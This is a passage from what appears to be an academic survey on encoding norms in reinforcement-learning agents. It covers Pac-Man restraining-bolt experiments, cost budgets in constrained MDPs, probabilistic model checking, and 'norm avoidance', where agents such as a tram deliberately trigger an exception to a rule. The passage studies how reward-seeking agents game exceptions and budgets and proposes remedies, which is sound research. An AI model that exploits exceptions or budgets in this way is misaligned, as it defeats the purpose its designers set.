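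The duty to stop after eating a ghost is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the evidence here is much stronger than in earlier Pac-Man experiments. The PPO agents ate about 220,000 ghosts in 200,000 games and failed to stop about 640 times, so they obeyed this duty 99.7 percent of the time. DQN ate 0.86 ghosts per game and was never recorded failing to stop, but it won only 77 percent of its games and missed the deadline in 12 percent. Agents without norms stopped less than 10 percent of the time after eating a ghost.

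### Learning from images

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on shrunken greyscale images of the game instead of features. The automata still received exact labels from the game, so the agents did not have to recognise violations themselves.

The vegan agent ate less than one ghost per 1,000 games. The vegetarian agent ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as when trained on features, because frightened ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to distinguish. The hungry agents missed the deadline in 14 percent of games and won only 65 percent, although the best of them matched the agents trained on features.

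For the three systems that combine hungry with the vegan ban, training on images produced no agents worth reporting. The agent receives the penalty for missing the hungry deadline only when the score reaches 100, long after the moves that caused it, but receives the penalty for eating a ghost immediately. It learns to avoid the immediate penalty first, and then has few chances to discover that eating one ghost would have prevented the later one. The automaton's state shows that the duty is still active, but this was evidently not enough. Neufeld and colleagues propose adding intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards fulfilling the duty.

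### Comparison with policy corrections

Two other methods, *policy fixes* and *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, use a planner to correct a learned policy where it would break a norm. The study compares their published results with its own for the vegan and vegetarian norms:

| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
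| Restraining bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The restraining bolts are clearly better for the vegan norm. For the vegetarian norm, neither version beats OFTEN-DEEPRL on both measures, since DQN scores higher but has more violations, and PPO has fewer violations but scores lower.

The restraining bolts were trained on more games, while the planners need an abstract model of the game and take longer per training step. The planners can handle only maintenance obligations, so the comparison leaves out the hungry deadline and therefore every conflict between norms.

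## Agents that trigger their own exceptions

When an exception cancels the cost of an act, a reward-seeking agent has a reason to make the exception apply. Suppose a city forbids its trams to exceed the speed limit unless they are behind schedule. An automated tram rewarded for each passenger can wait at a stop until it is late, take on extra passengers, and then speed to the next stop. It breaks no rule, so no automaton registers a cost and a theorem prover finds no violation.

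The tram is an example from Alcaraz, who uses the term *norm avoidance* for conduct that keeps to the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of preventing it. People do it too. Dog adoptions rose during the Covid-19 lockdowns, partly because a dog gave its owner a reason to go outside. A law against adopting a dog for that reason would also have caught people who had wanted one anyway and did nothing wrong by walking it.

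Alcaraz holds machines to a stricter standard than people, on the grounds that machines have no rights and cannot hide their intentions. The point about rights is weaker for an agent that acts on someone's behalf. A program that prepares tax returns, for instance, serves a client who is entitled to use the exemptions in the tax code.

### The cottage and the orange ghost

Alcaraz traces the problem to the deontic logic of the 1990s, particularly Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's regulations for holiday cottages, the source of the fence puzzle discussed earlier. An inland fence violates the ban on fences, whereas the seaside exception *defeats* the ban, so the ban does not apply. *Violated obligations in a defeasible deontic logic* (van der Torre, 1994) argues that violated and defeated obligations are fundamentally different, and that puzzles like Chisholm's are therefore not just about exceptions.

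Now suppose someone buys a plot by the sea because they want a fence. They have violated nothing, but they chose the circumstance that excuses them. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan write obligations with an explicit "unless" clause, so that something ought to be the case in given circumstances unless another condition holds. The clause alone does not determine whether the agent may bring about that condition. According to Alcaraz, the most notable later development was the idea that an agent controls some states of the world and not others. The works Alcaraz cites include van der Torre's *Reasoning about Obligations* (1997) and van der Torre and Tan's *Deliberate Robbery, or the Calculating Samaritan* (1998).

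In Alcaraz's Pac-Man example, eating ghosts is forbidden, but Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost that is next to him to protect himself. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so he gains points by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them. The exception is also badly drafted, because Pac-Man can rarely eat a ghost without first being next to it, so nearly the whole ban on eating orange ghosts is removed.

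Alcaraz credits this example to the 2022 paper on ethical goals by Neufeld and colleagues, but the exceptions tested there differ and apply only after a first violation. In one version, Pac-Man may eat a second ghost if it has the same colour as the first. Over 1,000 games he broke the rule 57 times and used the permission in 11 of those games. This is weak evidence of norm avoidance, because the supervisor let him break the rule only when he had no lawful move.

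The merchant's permission to cut wood when it carries none can be abused in the same way. If the merchant could stack its wood by the road and fetch it later, it could lawfully cut down a whole forest, one tree at a time. The experiments would not have revealed this, because the merchant lost points for unloading anywhere but the market.

Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from *reward hacking*, in which an agent optimises an imperfect substitute for the designer's real aim and serves that aim poorly. The tram does its job, since it carries more passengers and arrives on time, but not in the way the designer intended. Either problem can occur without the other. However, the distinction depends on what the real aim includes. If the designer also wants trams not to speed without good reason, the penalty for violations is an imperfect substitute for that aim, and norm avoidance is a kind of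 reward hacking. The narrower term is still useful because it identifies the exception as the source of the problem.

### Why a higher penalty does not help

Suppose the tram earns 100 points for leaving on time and keeping to the limit. Speeding while on schedule earns 115 minus a penalty p. Waiting for more passengers and then speeding earns 130, with no penalty because the tram is late. Any p above 15 deters the tram from speeding while on schedule, but waiting and then speeding remains the best policy however large p is. A budget of zero also allows this policy, since its recorded cost is zero.

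An obvious remedy is to charge separately for causing the exception, here by choosing to leave late. A charge above 30 makes leaving on time the best policy. But the tram may have a good reason to leave late, such as giving a passenger in a wheelchair extra time to board. The table compares a charge of 40 for leaving late with the same charge applied only if the tram leaves late and then speeds.

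| Morning | What the tram does | No charge | Charge for leaving late | Charge for leaving late and then speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Leaves on time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary | Waits for more passengers, then speeds | 130 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary | Waits for more passengers, keeps to the limit | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Wheelchair user at the stop | Leaves on time without the passenger | 100 | 100 | 100 |
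| Wheelchair user at the stop | Boards the passenger, then speeds | 125 | 85 | 85 |
| Wheelchair user at the stop | Boards the passenger, keeps to the limit | 115 | 75 | 115 |

With the charge for leaving late, the tram departs without the wheelchair user. Changing the amount does not fix this, because the charge must be above 30 to stop the tram from waiting for extra fares and below 25 for it to board the passenger. With the combined charge, the tram leaves on time on the ordinary morning, and on the other it boards the passenger and keeps to the limit.

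An automaton could detect the combined violation with the violation specification ◇(own_delay ∧ speeding), where own_delay is true while the tram is late by its own choice. A clock can show that the tram is late but not who caused the delay, so the designer also needs a test of responsibility.

### Two excuses

Alcaraz's 2026 definition separates *non-compliance* from violation. An agent is non-compliant when it does what a norm forbids, even if an exception applies, but it violates the norm only if no exception applies. For example, if lateness is an exception to the speed limit, a late tram that speeds is non-compliant but does not violate the norm.

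A step is norm avoidant if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does not comply with it, and neither of these excuses holds:

- An external cause defeated the norm, and the agent has no path to its goal that complies with it.
- The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The thesis words this slightly differently. It calls a step avoidant if "at least one" of the two conditions fails, so an agent would need both excuses. Alcaraz cannot mean this. A car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road has only the first excuse, yet Alcaraz counts its conduct as correct.

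### Who defeated the norm?

To apply the definition, the agent needs three signals at each step. The compliance signal C is −1 if the agent fails to comply with a norm and 0 otherwise. The defeat signal D is −1 while an exception applies and 0 otherwise. The goal signal G is 1 when the agent reaches a goal. The violation signal follows from the first two:

V = min(0, C − D).

If the tram speeds while on schedule, C is −1 and D is 0, so V is −1. If it speeds while late, both are −1 and V is 0. If it is late but keeps to the limit, C − D is 1, but the minimum caps V at 0.

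The agent learns a Q-function for each signal. The goal function is the undiscounted sum of the goals the agent expects to reach. The functions for compliance, defeat and violations use the lowest value ahead on the path. Alcaraz chose this because the defeat signal recurs at every step while an exception lasts, so a sum would make a longer route look worse just because it is longer. As a result, for any one norm, a path with ten violations has the same value as a path with one. Alcaraz allows a sum for violations where their number or duration matters, and a budget on the number of violations would need that sum.

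An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action had a higher value under the Q-function for defeat, meaning less expected defeat, than the one it took. At the tram stop, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so a tram that waits is responsible. If a fallen tree will make the tram late whatever it does, all its actions have the same value, so it is not responsible.

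The agent remembers the verdict. A further signal, C†, is −1 only when the agent is heading for non-compliance with a norm that it is responsible for defeating. C† serves as the combined charge in the table, and the responsibility test supplies the missing label own_delay. The test also partly answers a question that Neufeld left open in 2022 about how to tell a situation that the agent brought on itself from one outside its control.

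The test is strict because it has no threshold. If one road has a 2 percent chance of a blockage and another has 3 percent, a car that takes the second road is responsible for any blockage it meets there, even if it had a good reason to go that way. Alcaraz notes that other definitions of responsibility may fit the law better.

### Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O

Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which ranks the Q-functions in a lexicographic order:

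- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** ("compliant") adds two steps before reward. It reaches as many goals as possible, and then minimises non-compliance with all norms, including those that something else defeated.
- **Lex-O** ("opportunist") uses the same order as Lex-C, but it excuses non-compliance if the agent had earlier taken a path that was best for reaching some goal, minimised violations, and involved no expected non-compliance with norms the agent had defeated.

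Lex does not need to know which states are goals. For the other two methods, the designer has to label them.

Six test cases compare the methods with a policy that maximises reward alone. In the two energy cases, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its optimal amount from a shared pool.

| Case | Correct conduct | Reward alone | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
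| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only road | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. An agent could take less energy in order to buy more cheaply | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. An agent could take less energy to share with its neighbours, which is also a goal | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
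| 5. A tram could wait for more passengers and then speed | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. A tram could wait at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is also a goal | Wait, keep to the limit, and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex fails in case 2 because the car did not cause the obstacle. The pavement and the detour therefore tie on both criteria that Lex ranks above reward, so Lex takes the pavement, which is quicker. Lex-C ranks compliance with all norms above reward, so it takes the detour.

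In case 4, Lex and Lex-C let the agent share its energy but not buy more afterwards, because the agent itself defeated the rule against buying. Lex-O excuses the purchase because sharing was a compliant way to reach a separate goal. Whether Lex-O is right to do so is a moral judgement, and Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees. The same question arises for the tram that boards a wheelchair user. If speeding were then the only way to arrive on time, Lex-C would make the tram keep to the limit and arrive late. Lex-O could let it speed, provided that boarding the passenger counted as a goal.

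### How far the results go

What the tram may do in the two cases depends heavily on which outcomes are listed as goals. In case 5, extra passengers only add to the tram's reward, so waiting for them does not excuse speeding. In case 6, serving them is a goal, so the tram may wait. The tram can also make up the time lawfully in case 6. If it could not, Lex-O would allow it to speed. A designer who labelled every profitable outcome as a goal would give the agent an excuse to trigger almost any exception.

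The environments are also tiny, with a handful of states each, and every action has a single certain outcome. Alcaraz built them from three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent defeated the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether a second goal lies on a path that defeats the norm. Two of the eight combinations are impossible because a norm that something else has already defeated cannot be defeated again on the way to a second goal. The other six are the test cases. Since the questions come from the definition, Lex-O's perfect record confirms that the method implements the definition in these cases, but it is not evidence about larger environments.

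The comparison with reward alone is not very informative either, because that policy ignores norms and violates them in cases 3, 4 and 6. A better comparison would be an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward, as many of the methods in earlier sections do. Such an agent would probably take less energy in case 3 and speed after waiting in case 5, since both are lawful and increase reward.

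In environments with chance events, even a tiny risk of having to speed later would remove the tram's excuse for waiting, because Lex-O's excuse requires the expected non-compliance to be exactly zero. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin for such environments, but none of the six cases tests one.

None of the three methods covers agents that work together, a gap that Alcaraz acknowledges. Suppose two trams take turns blocking each other's track. Each is late because of the other, which it does not control, so neither counts as responsible under the test and both are allowed to speed.

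## What a cost budget can and cannot express

Even if the automata count every violation correctly, someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. The violation counts in the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues can serve as the costs of a constrained MDP, so one can work out what different budgets would permit.

### One budget or one per norm

Let Vᵢ be the expected discounted number of times a policy violates norm i. A single summed budget requires

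w₁V₁ + … + w_N V_N ≤ d,

where wᵢ is the share of the budget that one violation of norm i uses up. Separate budgets require V₁ ≤ d₁, V₂ ≤ d₂ and so on.

A summed budget lets the agent trade one norm against another. Suppose a missed deadline and a visit to a dangerous area each count as 1, and the merchant has a budget of 2 for a week of journeys. It may miss two deadlines, visit dangerous areas twice, or do each once, and it will choose whichever earns the most. Changing the weights changes how many missed deadlines equal one dangerous visit, but the agent can still trade one for the other.

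Penalty weights are a poor way to compare violations of different norms in a summed budget, because they reflect how much deterrence each norm needs, not how serious a violation is. With the computed weights for the merchant's deadline and the ban on danger, one step in danger would use as much of the budget as 3.7 missed deadlines, although the deadline is the more important norm.

With separate budgets, a merchant cannot make up for a late arrival by visiting fewer dangerous areas. But the limits may be impossible to meet together. If the only way to arrive on time leads through two dangerous areas, no policy can meet both a limit of zero missed deadlines and a limit of one visit to danger. One fallback is to rank policies by how many of the limits they meet, a ranking that *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines for rewards in general. This ignores how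 far a policy misses a limit, so exceeding the limit on danger by one visit counts the same as exceeding it by ten.

### Penalty weights as multipliers

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraints into the objective. With R for the expected reward, the agent maximises

R − λ₁(V₁ − d₁) − … − λ_N(V_N − d_N),

where each λᵢ is a *multiplier*, a number of at least zero. For fixed multipliers the terms λᵢdᵢ are constants, so the best policy is the one that a penalty of λᵢ per violation would produce. The difference is that a designer picks a penalty and accepts whatever number of violations results, whereas a constrained learner starts from the limit and adjusts the penalty:

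λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Vᵢ − dᵢ)).

The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are below it, and η sets the size of the steps.

The merchant introduced at the start has three policies, which earn 100 points with no violations, 130 with one, and 150 with two. Any penalty between 20 and 30 leads to exactly one violation. If market prices double, that range becomes 40 to 60, and the update rule moves the penalty into it.

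Sometimes no fixed penalty gives an agent a reason to behave as it would under a chosen limit. With a budget of half a violation per journey, the merchant does best by following the cautious policy on half its journeys and the middling one on the rest, for an average of 115 points. The middling policy is better than the cautious one if the penalty is below 30 and worse if it is above 30. At exactly 30 the two are tied, so the merchant has no reason to mix them equally.

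The update rule produces the mixture only on average. Starting from a penalty of 10 with η = 10, the penalty rises to 25, 30 and 35, and then alternates between 30 and 35. If the agent picks the middling policy when there is a tie, it alternates between one violation and none. When training stops, the agent has one of these two policies rather than the mixture.

The learning algorithm is another source of error. When the "hungry" and "vegan" norms conflicted in the 2026 Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues, DQN missed the hungry deadline far more often than PPO did under the same penalties. If the designer had allowed misses in at most 5 percent of games, PPO would have met that limit, but DQN would have exceeded it eightfold.

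Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a fixed trade-off with a threshold. In their simulation, a drone carries a heart to a hospital in high winds, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70 percent of the time. The drone must avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward is worth 142 points but nearly always breaks this rule.

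One method updated the policy at each step by averaging two directions, one that raises the reward and one that raises the probability of compliance. The probability rose to almost 1, and the value fell below 110. Another method raised compliance whenever the probability was under 0.75 and otherwise raised the reward. The probability stayed around 0.75, and the value was almost 120. The fixed average happened to give more compliance than necessary here, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that it is not guaranteed to reach the threshold.

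### The pacifist merchant on a budget

A single total can also hide whether the agent made up for its violations. An example is the pacifist merchant in the 2024 paper by Neufeld and colleagues. If each visit to a dangerous area counts once, however many steps it lasts, a visit that ends in surrender (a "repaired" violation) costs 5 points and one that ends in a fight costs 125. A total of 125 could therefore mean 25 surrenders or one fight.

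A budget of 125 allows either 25 repaired violations or one unrepaired violation. The weights computed in 2025 give almost the same ratio, about 24 to one. If each repaired visit gains the merchant 2 points and a fight gains it 80, the merchant will use the whole budget on the fight.

Separate budgets do not link the repair to the violation either. If a merchant may visit danger up to ten times and leave at most one visit unrepaired, a merchant that visits ten times and surrenders nine times is within both limits. So is a merchant that visits once and fights, even though it has repaired none of its violations.

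A constraint can refer to the share directly. Let V be the expected number of visits and U the expected number of unrepaired ones. The rule "at most a tenth of violations go unrepaired" is

U − 0.1V ≤ 0.

The requirement that the expected number of repaired violations be at least 90% of the expected total is linear in the expected counts, so it fits into a constrained MDP as one more cost with a budget of zero. Each unrepaired violation costs 0.9, and each repaired one costs −0.1.

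The negative cost causes the same problem as a surplus refund, because nine repaired violations offset one unrepaired violation. Suppose a fight would gain the merchant 60 points, and each needless visit that ends in surrender loses it 5. Nine such visits lose 45 points and make the fight permissible. The merchant comes out 15 points ahead, so the duty to make amends gives it a reason to break the primary duty more often.

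The total therefore needs its own limit. If one visit is unavoidable and the limit is V ≤ 1, the merchant cannot add needless visits, and it may fight on at most one journey in ten. A stricter rule would require a 90 percent chance of repair after each violation separately, so that earlier repairs could not offset a later fight. Constraints like Gan and Mandal's, which limit the expected future cost after every history, may be a way to impose this rule.

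Discounting distorts the share of violations that may go unrepaired if the agent has time to make its repair. Suppose the agent has ten steps to apologise, so the automaton registers a missing apology ten steps after the violation. With γ = 0.9, the missing apology counts only 0.35 times as much as the violation, so the constraint allows about 29 percent of violations to go unrepaired instead of 10 percent.

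### When the primary duty has a budget of zero

A strict prohibition can be expressed as a budget of zero. Violation costs are never negative, so their expected sum is zero only if the agent has no chance of ever violating the norm. But a contrary-to-duty obligation then never comes into force, and its budget has no effect. The secondary duty is lost, as it was when a single temporal formula combined it with the primary one. If a violation is unavoidable, as on the merchant's map, no policy meets the zero budget.

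The secondary duty still matters in the first case, because the designer's model of the world may be wrong. An agent that was never supposed to enter a dangerous area may end up in one after a sensor fails. The constrained problem gave the agent no incentive to surrender its goods there rather than fight, and it may never have practised either response.

Rewards have the same limitation. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that always stays in one of two states. No reward can rank a policy that acts well in the other state above an otherwise identical policy that acts badly there, since both earn the same from the start. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that the policies lead to the same outcomes, so they are equally good. That is reasonable for a goal such as reaching the market, but less convincing for contrary-to-duty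 obligations, which are meant to guide an agent that has ended up where it should not be.

A designer can train the agent on the secondary duty by starting some episodes in states where the agent has already broken the primary one, and applying the secondary budget from there. Where a violation is unavoidable, the designer can set the primary budget to the lowest expected number of violations that any policy achieves.

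### Averages and delays

An ordinary budget limits an average over runs. A merchant that commits no violations on 99 journeys and 100 on the next therefore meets a limit of one violation per journey, although a court would not excuse the hundredth journey because the others were lawful.

A budget on expected cost can limit the share of journeys that contain more than one violation. The automaton counts violations up to two and assigns a single cost of 1 when the second occurs. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability that a journey contains more than one violation, so a budget of 0.01 means that at least 99 percent of journeys contain at most one.

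The same memory can make repeat offences count for more. Skalse and Abate show that ordinary rewards cannot do this in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, their totals differ only by a positive factor and a constant. So no reward can be built whose total is, say, the square of another reward's total.

A counter changes this because the state now includes the number of past violations. Costs of 1, 3 and 5 for the first three violations give running totals of 1, 4 and 9, the squares of the count. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception when the environment's state reveals the path taken, but object that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment. A violation counter requires only the labels, although it must stop counting at some finite number.

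Discounting can weaken a continuing duty almost to nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent could obey for the first 44 steps and then violate the duty at every step after that. Its discounted violations would total 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within a budget of 0.1. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations when episodes have a fixed end, which would prevent this.

### Does an allowance become a price?

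A budget above zero allows some violations, which raises the question of whether the norm still forbids anything. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A sanction makes a person's costs jump when their conduct becomes unlawful. Cooter recommends sanctions when lawmakers can identify the right conduct more easily than they can measure the harm, and prices when the harm is easier to measure.

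A penalty weight resembles a price, since each violation adds the same amount to the agent's total cost and the agent may commit as many as it can cover. With a budget, the penalty jumps when the agent exceeds the limit, rather than between compliance and a first violation. Violations within the limit carry no penalty, so a merchant with a budget of one violation prefers the middling policy to the cautious one.

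The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found in *A Fine Is a Price* that people can treat a fine in the same way. Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on the staff, but after the centres introduced the fine, they saw the extra time as a service they could buy.

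This explanation does not apply to a reward-maximising agent, which has no guilt for the fine to displace. Raising the penalty for breaking a norm never makes the agent's best policy break it more often. The study is more relevant to the agent's operators. A company whose delivery robots are allowed ten traffic violations a month may come to feel entitled to all ten.

Supporters of budgets can argue that a limit on unavoidable violations does not permit violations, but only if the limit depends on what the agent could have avoided. On a map with a safe road, a limit of one visit to danger would permit the agent to visit danger once unnecessarily.

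The budget must also leave some margin for chance, because a self-driving car cannot drive with zero risk of collision. A threshold of one collision per million trips allows for that risk but does not make collisions permissible. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend basing the threshold on a risk analysis, and Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components.

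An agent that maximises reward will use its whole violation budget if that increases its reward. If the budget allows one collision per million trips and careful driving causes one per ten million, the car can drive faster until the risk is ten times higher. One remedy is to also penalise each violation, even within the budget. With a budget of one violation and a penalty of 35, the merchant chooses the cautious policy, because the penalty reduces the middling one's value to 95. The penalty discourages avoidable violations, and the budget caps the total if the penalty is too low.

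Tulcan's thesis *Built to Behave* (2026) extends the restraining bolt so that an agent may break a norm when the values behind the norm justify it. A driver could then cross a solid line to avoid a child, since the line is there to protect people. Under a numerical allowance, this crossing counts the same as one made to save time. To separate the two cases, the designer must specify the values and how they bear on each norm.

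### What a single reward cannot express

The merchant's example suggested that no fixed penalty can replace a budget of half a violation. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. They consider maximising one reward while another reaches a threshold, where policies that miss the threshold rank below all those that meet it. No single reward ranks all policies in this order, except in degenerate cases such as when every policy meets the threshold. A single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

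Mixing two of the merchant's policies shows why. Suppose the merchant follows the greedy policy with probability p and the cautious one otherwise. It then earns 100 + 50p points and commits 2p violations on average. With a budget of one violation, the mixture improves as p rises to 0.5, and beyond that it ranks below every policy within the budget. With a penalty of λ per violation, the mixture's value is 100 + (50 − 2λ)p. This is linear in p, so no λ can make it rise until p = 0.5 and then drop.

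The result concerns the whole ranking of policies. If only the best policy mattered, then for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward would make it the best. Skalse and Abate argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because learning in complex environments rarely finds the best one.

Adding memory to the state does not remove this limitation. An automaton reads one run at a time, and a single run does not show how many violations the policy commits on average, so a budget has to be a separate constraint.

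Automata can, however, handle norms about consistency, which rewards for individual actions cannot always express. Abel and colleagues use the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A legal counterpart is the duty to treat like cases alike. Suppose a clerk must ask either both of two applicants for proof of address or neither. Let a and b be the rewards for asking the first and the second applicant, with zero for not asking. For asking neither to be better than asking only one, a and b must both be negative. Asking both is then worse than asking only one, so no choice of a and b ranks both fair policies above both unfair ones.

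An automaton solves the problem by recording how the clerk treated the first applicant and registering a violation if the second is treated differently. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, can produce some rankings of policies that ordinary rewards cannot. Temporal formulas can also produce some of these rankings, but they cannot produce some that ordinary rewards can.

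Several budgets can also express requirements that one reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a suitable set of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies (those without randomness). For the clerk, two budgets are enough. One requires that the probability of asking the first applicant not exceed that of asking the second, and the other requires the reverse. But a clerk who tosses a separate coin for each applicant also meets both budgets, while treating the two differently half the time, which the automaton would register as violations.

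Abel and colleagues tested how common such problems are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies the best. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So a designer who computes penalties for one map cannot assume that any single set will work on every map.

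### Permissions that keep an option open

The permissions discussed so far let an agent do something without a cost. A permission can also protect someone's options. If the residents of a care home may leave whenever they like, a robot that manages the doors must keep an exit available even when nobody wants to leave.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal* because they concern what is possible rather than what happens. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. They show that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one known environment. But unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible, no single reward expresses it in every environment, because an action that leaves a way back in one environment can cut it off in another.

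Even with memory, an automaton cannot determine from a trace whether residents were free to leave, because the trace contains only what happened. If no resident tries a locked door, the trace contains no refused exit. The designer has to add a label such as exit_available, along with a way to compute it. A sensor is enough for a single lock, but if leaving also depends on lifts, corridors and staff, the program needs a model of the building to determine whether a route exists. An automaton can then count the steps at which the label is false, and a budget can limit that count.

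### Checking obligations against a policy

A designer can check a finished policy against a norm instead of putting a cost into training. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this with *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), whose formulas put limits on the probability of events. For example, P≥0.75[□¬playground] is true of a policy if it has at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding the playground throughout a run.

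Their program first computes the policy with the highest reward, then removes every action the policy does not take, and finally uses a model checker to calculate the exact probability. On a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each reported check took 21 to 25 seconds.

They distinguish their problem from a constrained MDP because their problem limits an undiscounted probability instead of a discounted cost. For simple formulas the two are close. The probability of ever flying over the playground equals the expected value of an undiscounted cost that an automaton registers only on the first such flight. PCTL can express more than a cost budget when one probability statement contains another, such as a requirement that a safe landing remain likely at every point of the flight.

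The method can check contrary-to-duty obligations from the state in which they arise. In one test, a drone must reach a checkpoint on the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground, it must then return to the start with probability at least 0.6. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas force the drone north and check this secondary duty from there. The check therefore works even if the drone would never go north on its own, whereas a budget of zero would have made the secondary duty meaningless.

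But their logic derives these duties from the agent's rewards. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its best policies bring about, so the drone has a duty to visit the checkpoint because the experimenters put a high reward there. By the same definition, a merchant whose best policy was to fight the bandits would be obliged to fight them. The check is useful for establishing what a reward-maximising agent will do after a violation, but the norm itself has to come from somewhere else. In the playground experiment, it comes from the designers, who impose the threshold whatever the rewards are.

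Conditional norms are harder to write with probabilities. In another test, the drone may fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint for a safety inspection. The formula requires a probability of more than 0.9 of visiting the checkpoint if the probability of crossing the playground is at least 0.75. Read literally, it exempts a drone that crosses the playground uninspected on 74 percent of its flights. A violation specification avoids this by describing the event itself:

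¬checkpoint U playground.

It becomes true when the drone reaches the playground without having visited the checkpoint, and a budget of 0.25 would limit how often this happens.

The automaton would also improve the drone's performance. In the experiment, a policy that visited the checkpoint was worth less than 40 points, while one that avoided the playground was worth almost 120. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the policy could not change after the inspection, when the faster route over the playground became permissible. In a product MDP, the state includes whether the inspection has taken place, so the drone could switch to the faster route afterwards.

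Makarova and Abbas build the check into the search for a policy. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and improves it one state at a time, considering only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough. The final policy always complies, but it may be one that could be improved only by changing several states at once. Random exploration helped somewhat, but on the harder of two small test problems with a hazard to avoid, even the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs. A constrained MDP with a known model avoids this problem if randomised policies are acceptable, because it can be solved as a linear program.

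Makarova and Abbas also cite recent work that comes closer to a budget over automaton costs. This work uses automata to encode conditions on infinite runs and maximises reward among the policies that satisfy those conditions. The norm experiments have not yet adopted such methods.

With a small change, the 2026 penalty search by Neufeld and colleagues could enforce budgets. The program would discard every set of penalties whose agents exceed a violation limit, then pick the remaining set with the highest game score. The limit would be only as reliable as the measurement of violations. Each trial included 5,000 games in total, enough to check a limit of one violation per hundred games but far too few for one per million. For limits that strict, the designer would need a model of the environment and an exact calculation like Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's.
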